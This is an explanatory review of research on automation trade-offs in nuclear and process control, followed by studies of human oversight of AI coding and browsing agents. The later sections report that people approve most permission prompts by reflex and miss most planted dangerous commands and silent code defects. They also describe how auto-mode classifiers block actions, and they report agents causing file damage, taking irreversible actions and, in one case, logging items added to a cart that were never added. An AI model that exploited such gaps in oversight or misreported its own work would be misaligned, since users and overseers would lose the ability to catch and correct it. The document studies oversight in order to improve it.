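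If the rule holds in real plants, designers may have to give up some everyday performance so that operators can handle failures. Pooled laboratory results support the rule, though more weakly for failures than for routine work. Two researchers who tested it with licensed nuclear operators did not find the predicted drawbacks, and they and the rule's supporters still disagree about why.

### Eighteen experiments, ranked

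In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two amounts of automation. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so they worked with ranks. They counted a condition as more automated if the machine did more within one stage of the work or took over a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

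They then ranked the same conditions by result, giving different ranks only where a difference was statistically significant. If one of three conditions did better than the other two, and those two did not differ significantly, the best condition got rank 3 and the others got 1.5 each.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if results always rise with automation, −1 if they always fall, and 0 if there is no overall trend. The table gives the average tau across studies. The last column gives the probability that, if automation made no difference, the average would be at least that far in the predicted direction.

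| Measure | Studies | Average tau | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | about 0.11 |

The researchers reported a *p* of 0.056 for workload, but their test statistic (*t* = −1.284 from 12 studies) gives about 0.11. The usual two-sided test would double every *p* in the column, leaving only the routine benefit on the main task below 0.05. But the ranking may also hide real effects, because it treats studies too small to detect a difference as showing no difference.

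The most useful result for designers came from the six studies that crossed the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the machine chooses for them, perhaps because making a choice helps a person remember the situation.

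Little evidence supports the −0.90 figure. Judging by the values for each study, only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own group. The boundary is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, but two experiments can't establish it for every kind of work.

The pooled results also undermine the popular advice to choose a medium level of automation, because each step up seemed to bring both some benefit and some risk. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies. The researchers saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but with so few professionals they had little chance of detecting such an effect.

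### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden reactor project in Norway, tested the rule with eight licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. They reported the study in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through a long checklist and can carry out some of the steps. The system had four settings, from manual to highly automated.

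In a 2024 rejoinder to their critics, Skraaning and Jamieson described what the crews faced:

1. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the system that relieves excess pressure, opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could shut off the flow with a separate block valve.
2. A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, brought the relief system into use. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly, or the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would drop fast.
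3. The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again and exposed the same fault.

Each crew met four versions of this scenario, one at each setting, with a different valve and a different disturbance every time.

The automation setting had no significant effect on how fast the crews responded, how well they performed or how much workload they reported. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. The overall difference in awareness between the four settings was borderline (*p* = 0.05), but a test for a steady rise gave a clearer result (*p* = 0.01).

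In their own ratings, however, the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop the more the system did. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already presented these ratings as the only support they found in the experiment for the lumberjack effect.

The same presentation covers an earlier experiment on a French simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but had no significant effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. However, the printed statistics imply only six participants. Most were engineers working alone, and participants didn't have to use the procedure system.

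A third study, from 2009, came closest to supervisory control with override. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and did the basic monitoring, and operators stepped in when something failed. Researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, using performance scores, video, interviews and a button that an expert pressed while watching. They classed 17 cases as probable losses of track and 127 as cases where operators had kept track. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The experiment varied the displays, staffing and difficulty of the scenarios, but apparently not the amount of automation, so it can't show whether the same operators would have done better with less automation.

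### Was the valve an automation failure?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the crews had not faced a failure that could test the rule, because a valve broke while the procedure system kept working. A proper test would have required the procedure system itself to suddenly become unavailable, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical state. More help from a working system should not make people worse at dealing with a broken valve, and might well make them better.

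Skraaning and Jamieson point out that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, which couldn't go on to the next step until the relief system was in the right state. Operators then lose the machine's help even if its software has no fault. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what happens when automation stalls, but it doesn't cover automation that keeps running and does the wrong thing, which is the case an override exists for.

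Wickens and colleagues also rejected the measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had operators rate, after each scenario, how important various plant readings had been, and counted how often the operators agreed with experts. The researchers did not freeze the simulation to ask about its current state. An operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

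This is a strong objection. The defence is that freezing a simulation interrupts the crew, and that the ratings were meant to capture the same thing as an earlier eye-tracking measure. In two studies, the eye-tracking scores correlated moderately with answers to freeze questions (about 0.5 in absolute value), but this supports the ratings only indirectly because they are a different measure. Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint of a double standard is stronger, because the 2014 meta-analysis itself accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as operators' errors.

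Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning had therefore added data from two more scenarios in the same series, and again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or performance (*p* = 0.70). They estimated a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect in this larger set. That estimate assumes an effect of a certain size, so the result is stronger evidence against a large penalty than against a small one.

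Finally, the lumberjack effect is a tradeoff between routine performance and performance after a failure, and Wickens and colleagues noted that the 2020 article included no measure of routine performance. However, in a 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning listed what seems to be the same experiment as showing no effect on routine performance, and left the entry for performance after a failure blank.

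In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. In 2024, Endsley objected, among other things, that the operators had no competing tasks and that the order of the conditions might have affected the results. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that problems accumulated in parallel throughout each scenario and that they had randomised the order, but they conceded that balancing it more systematically would have been good practice. With only eight crews, random ordering could easily have put one condition late in the sequence more often than the others.

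Endsley's critics and allies also disagree about what would refute the rule. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, so a realistic experiment that doesn't show the effect counts heavily against it. Its defenders can treat it as a statement about probabilities, which a few null results would not refute. A designer needs an estimate of how large the penalty is in a particular kind of plant. The Halden results suggest that it is not large for nuclear crews whose automation stalls, but they provide little evidence about crews whose automation misleads them.

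### The failures that experiments leave out

The dispute over the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask which failures experimenters usually stage. They sorted automation failures by mechanism. In an elementary failure, the machine loses a function, for instance because its power is cut. In a systemic failure, the parts may work as designed and still produce a bad result, for example when automation operates outside the conditions it was designed for or masks a component fault. A third group is breakdowns in the interaction between person and machine, such as when a hidden mode changes what the system will do.

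A review by Kanaan and Donmez, which Skraaning and Jamieson discuss, applied this list to research on automated driving. It found 93 studies with failures that fit the list. Of these studies, 82 used unexpected or hidden modes of operation and only two used systemic failures. Many of the studies staged nearly the same takeover.

Shayne Loft, another researcher in the exchange, acknowledged a related weakness in his own experiments. The automation usually fails a fixed number of times at random moments, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In aviation and defence, Loft had seen operators learn the circumstances in which automation fails, which let them predict when they would have to step in.

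Laboratory results could be too pessimistic about professionals. An operator who knows that a controller copes badly with low flow can watch it closely at low flow and relax otherwise, while a student facing random failures cannot. The results could also be too optimistic, because even an expert has no pattern to recognise in a systemic failure that nobody has met before, and few experiments have tested such failures.

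### Other evidence from realistic work

Other studies with experts or nuclear procedures fit the laboratory pattern better. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested experts on a realistic railway signalling simulation with three levels of automation. Workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and when trains were disrupted. This confirms the benefits of automation, but the study did not test how operators perform when the automation itself fails.

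Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures for a nuclear plant. The most automated version improved performance and reduced mental workload, but lowered situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning found that a similar procedure system raised situation awareness, so the nuclear evidence is inconsistent even on the direction of this effect.

The second chemical-plant experiment by Le Blanc and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory falls between the student studies and a real control room. Its 16 participants worked at the laboratory, and four had experience as process operators. They spent about ten hours on the task, and before the tests began they had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. During the tests, pumps sometimes lost flow without explicit warning. The table shows how long at least one reading was out of range during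 one minute.

| Mode | Minute before a planned change | Minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 seconds | 7.0 seconds | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 0.13 |

This is a clear example of the lumberjack effect. The intermediate mode, in which operators approved the computer's proposals, lost little performance in normal operation and kept most of the advantage of manual control after a fault.

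Whether the intermediate mode is the better choice depends on how common faults are. It cost 1.6 seconds more than the automatic mode in an ordinary minute and saved 9.7 seconds in the minute after a fault. On total time out of range, it therefore comes out ahead only if more than about one minute in seven follows a fault:

1.6 / (1.6 + 9.7) = 0.14

No real plant has faults that often. The calculation is rough because the experimenters introduced faults only when every reading was in range, and because it treats all seconds out of range as equally bad. If the priority is avoiding a shutdown or an accident, the doubled shutdown rate in the automatic mode could outweigh much smooth running.

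Averaged over all modes, time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth, and participants were still improving. A professional with years of experience at the same plant might do far better than any of them, but the experiment doesn't show whether such experience would also close the gap between the modes.

The findings on awareness are much weaker than those on performance. When asked about recent events, participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode and 5.73 in automatic mode. When asked which readings were out of range, they scored slightly lower in manual mode, possibly because more was going wrong. Such a small loss of awareness could hardly explain a threefold difference in time out of range. Le Blanc and colleagues called for experiments with real nuclear operators in a full control room.

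### Can a single level describe a plant?

Kaber, who devised the ten-level table with Endsley, later criticised such schemes. In a 2018 article, he was concerned that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and that models of how one person processes information might not describe operators of complex systems. According to EE World Online's summary of the article, he also took up complaints that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question.

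Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the levels of automation and make them more detailed. He found them handy and thought human factors researchers had no replacement to offer designers. He also cited the levels of driving automation as evidence that engineers find the idea useful.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that researchers could address some of these concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others. Sheridan, whose scale started the tradition, doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines, and expected large systems to remain a matter of experience and trial and error.

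Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to consider dropping the levels of automation. They had tried to apply them to six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment, which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had already classified. A nuclear plant has many automatic devices, including controllers that hold a temperature steady, interlocks that block dangerous actions, protections that trip when a limit is passed, and programs that switch groups of components on and off. The researchers counted how many devices acted and for how long, then subtracted the work that operators did by hand. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios. For example, a scenario in which one controller runs for an hour looks highly automated when measured by duration but barely automated when measured by number of actions.

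Several airlines also began with strict definitions of levels of automation, according to a US government working group that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. They gave them up because pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer separately and in many combinations. In a separate interview study, airline pilots said they chose how much automation to use as the flight went on, based on the weather, the route and the crew's competence. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

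These examples show that one level can't describe a whole plant, but a level can still describe a single function. In a valve test, for example, it is clear whether the software or the operator chooses the next step. The Halden experiment relied on this clarity, since its four settings were levels of one procedure system. A level is therefore best assigned to a task, and a prediction about the whole control room should account for everything else the crew is doing.

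### Where this leaves the override

Supervisory control with override lies beyond the critical boundary in the stages that Onnasch and colleagues used, because the machine chooses and acts. Their 2014 analysis therefore suggests that an override protects less well than decision support, in which the person makes every choice.

The analysis can't show how having an override compares with having none, because a single trend across all levels of automation hides the difference between the top two. In the robot-arm experiment, operators with an override recovered faster than operators without one, yet the analysis counted the experiment as evidence that more automation makes recovery worse (a tau of −0.41).

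The Idaho experiment suggests that being able to override the machine is not enough. In its automatic mode, participants could easily take over any pump or valve by right-clicking on it and selecting manual. But the loss of flow was easy to miss, and they still did worst after a fault.

Letting operators veto automatic actions, instead of requiring their consent, doesn't reliably make the job easier. In a simulated nuclear emergency, researchers compared a procedure system that waited for the operator's agreement with one that acted unless the operator objected. With the veto, operators responded faster to a side task, which suggests they had attention to spare, but their own ratings and their heart rhythms indicated higher workload.

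Better displays may help operators least when they most need them to override the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing improved their performance when it controlled individual components. A further experiment did not reproduce the benefit when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure by itself.

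## Do people who supervise AI agents step in when they should?

AI agents have put people with no operator training in charge of highly automated systems. A programmer describes a feature, and the agent plans the work, edits the files and runs the code while the programmer watches or does something else. Usage logs show how often people interrupt an agent, but not how often they should have. In controlled tests, people supervising agents have missed most of the errors that nothing alerted them to.

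### How the products share control

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run with different amounts of supervision. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in manual mode it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, which is management by consent. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the actions in the user's place. The user can still interrupt, so auto mode is much closer to supervisory control with override.

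Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August. Auto mode's classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system falls back to manual approval.

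Users of ChatGPT agent could take over the browser at any point. OpenAI also designed the agent to pause when a site required a login and prompt the user to take control. This prompt was more like a Level 3 car's takeover request than an override, because the agent initiated the handover and nothing had gone wrong.

OpenAI has since replaced the product with ChatGPT Work. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes its permission settings. By default, the agent asks before it uses a website. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after checking them for relevance and risk, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. Under all three settings, users must separately confirm consequential actions.

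Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, also involves the user before the work starts. In an example from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the agent buys museum tickets. The user can edit the plan so that the agent prefers the museums' own websites, take over the browser if the agent gets stuck, and approve the payment.

### What usage logs show

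In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how habits change with experience among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 and used it interactively. It counted a session as automatically approved if the agent ran without any manual approval. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. The figures below come from a summary by jc-aiwiki.

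| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions or more) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Experienced users may interrupt agents more often because they watch for trouble instead of checking every step. The switch to automatic approval could also explain the increase. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, and has little need to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if people were paying less attention.

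The experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone who had signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably given up long before reaching that number. Anthropic also cautions, in text that The Greek Courier reprinted, that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the shift may just be people changing a setting to suit themselves.

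Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, because they trusted it more, or both.

We can't separate these explanations using a log, because it records that somebody interrupted but not whether the agent was about to do something wrong. The 9 per cent of turns that were interrupted may include overrides that prevented a mistake, needless overrides and users who changed their minds, and every mistake that nobody caught is in the other 91 per cent. To count missed and needless overrides, someone has to judge the agent's actions independently or plant known errors.

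### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't show that, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. The settings people choose are better evidence. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

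Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Performance fell much less among Mackworth's participants, who watched a pointer on a dial. But they knew what to look for and saw it often, while the testers saw one dangerous command per session and had no warning of it.

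The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. More importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked by mistake. A useless classifier that blocked every command would also have scored 100 per cent.

Anthropic's figures also make it possible to work out how much a human reviewer would add to the classifier. The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped

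937 + 6 = 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 per cent

instead of 89.0 per cent. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5 per cent of those it let through (6 of 116). The commands that fooled the machine seem to have been harder for people too, though six is a small number. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do much better than one who had to click through all of them. The experiment didn't test that.

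After repeated blocks, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, the same kind of review in which the testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Unlike the testers' routine prompts, the blocks may alert the user that something is wrong.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

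Even an attentive reviewer needs a prompt that contains the relevant information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only things that went wrong, they can't show how often careful approval prevented harm.

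### Errors in work that looks finished

Many users let the agent finish and then check the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect in the last two, where the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

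Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 per cent. They had rarely accepted the code without doing anything:

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
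| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by another route |

The biggest loss was between the first two rows. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this error, and asking the agent to "check" its code might not either. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Participants who only repeated a general check weren't testing anything that could fail.

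Participants were also confident when they failed to fix a silent defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others, and they spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful tasks. A company that measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward less effective supervisors.

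A visible failure may briefly make people more attentive. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, it fades much sooner than the effect of ten minutes of manual control in the engine-monitoring experiments.

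The results also depended heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest, so 39 per cent is not a general rate for programmers. Participants reviewed the agent's work after it had finished, so the experiment did not test whether they would interrupt an agent while it was running.

Better displays have so far improved speed more than accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface for Magentic-UI that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18), although the study could have been too small to detect a real gain. Worryingly, when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display (0.85).

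### How agents differ from aircraft and plants

Pilots and plant operators watch a fairly stable set of readings, but an AI agent produces a stream of plans, commands, web pages and explanations, often faster than anyone can read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this overloads users, who are also trying to get their own work done. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it takes too much time or attention.

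The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 per cent ran for over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Someone who comes back halfway through has to work out what has happened, much like a ship's operator who has been interrupted, except that the agent keeps working in the meantime.

Physics determines how long a driver has to take over from a car, whereas an agent can delete a database in the time it takes to run one command. Irreversible actions seem to be rare, as tianpan.co reports from Anthropic's data that they made up 0.8 per cent of agents' actions and that 73 per cent of actions involved a human in some way. But at that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions will take about four that nobody can undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request that arrives after an irreversible action "notification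 rather than control".

A user may also supervise several agents at once. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks in Magentic-UI at the same time. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got 16 of 31 wrong. One participant ordered a pizza with two extras and believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to the cart, when the cart held only two. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these errors came from divided attention.

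If people are poor at catching an agent's bad steps in time, it may be better to prevent those steps. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's ability to correct such actions, once visible, by as much.

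Claude Code's users also seem to take plans more seriously than single commands, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents and 3 per cent of permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or more a matter of taste. But a plan is also short, arrives before any harm is done, and concerns something the user knows about, namely what they want. Approving a plan doesn't protect users from an agent that departs from it. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) used planning alongside advance restrictions, live monitoring and review afterwards.

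Stopping an agent is easier than taking over from it, because whoever gives the order needs to know only that the job should stop, not how to finish it. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But an agent that acts once a second could take another 35 actions in that time, and halting it doesn't undo any of them.

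### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
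- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item requires more than a kill switch. Stopping an agent immediately while it is moving records between two databases could leave some records in neither. As with the robot arm, the designer has to decide in advance what a safe state is.

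These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary coding and shopping agents are usually not classed as high-risk, though an agent that screened job applicants probably would be.

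Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch, so what it requires depends largely on what "effectively" means in practice. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 articles, several of them on vehicles and ships. They conclude that an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to change it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) adds time, training, authority and expertise in the subject, all conditions that an employer controls.

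Some experimental evidence suggests that expertise helps people supervise agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these findings are right, a company that wants good overseers should look for people who know the work, because a course on using the agent won't replace that knowledge.

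Overseers may struggle to keep that expertise if the agent does all the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that employers rotate overseers, preserve their skills and teach them to recognise fatigue, and that developers add pauses at important decisions. They base these proposals largely on older automation research and early studies of AI use, and do not test them on agents. People could easily end up clicking through the extra pauses.

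*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes between controls that exist on paper, controls that people use, and controls that change an outcome. An employer could test whether a control changes outcomes by planting harmless fake errors in the agent's work, as Anthropic did with its dangerous prompts. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards. Planting errors would let the employer measure how often overseers catch them, and would give overseers something to find.
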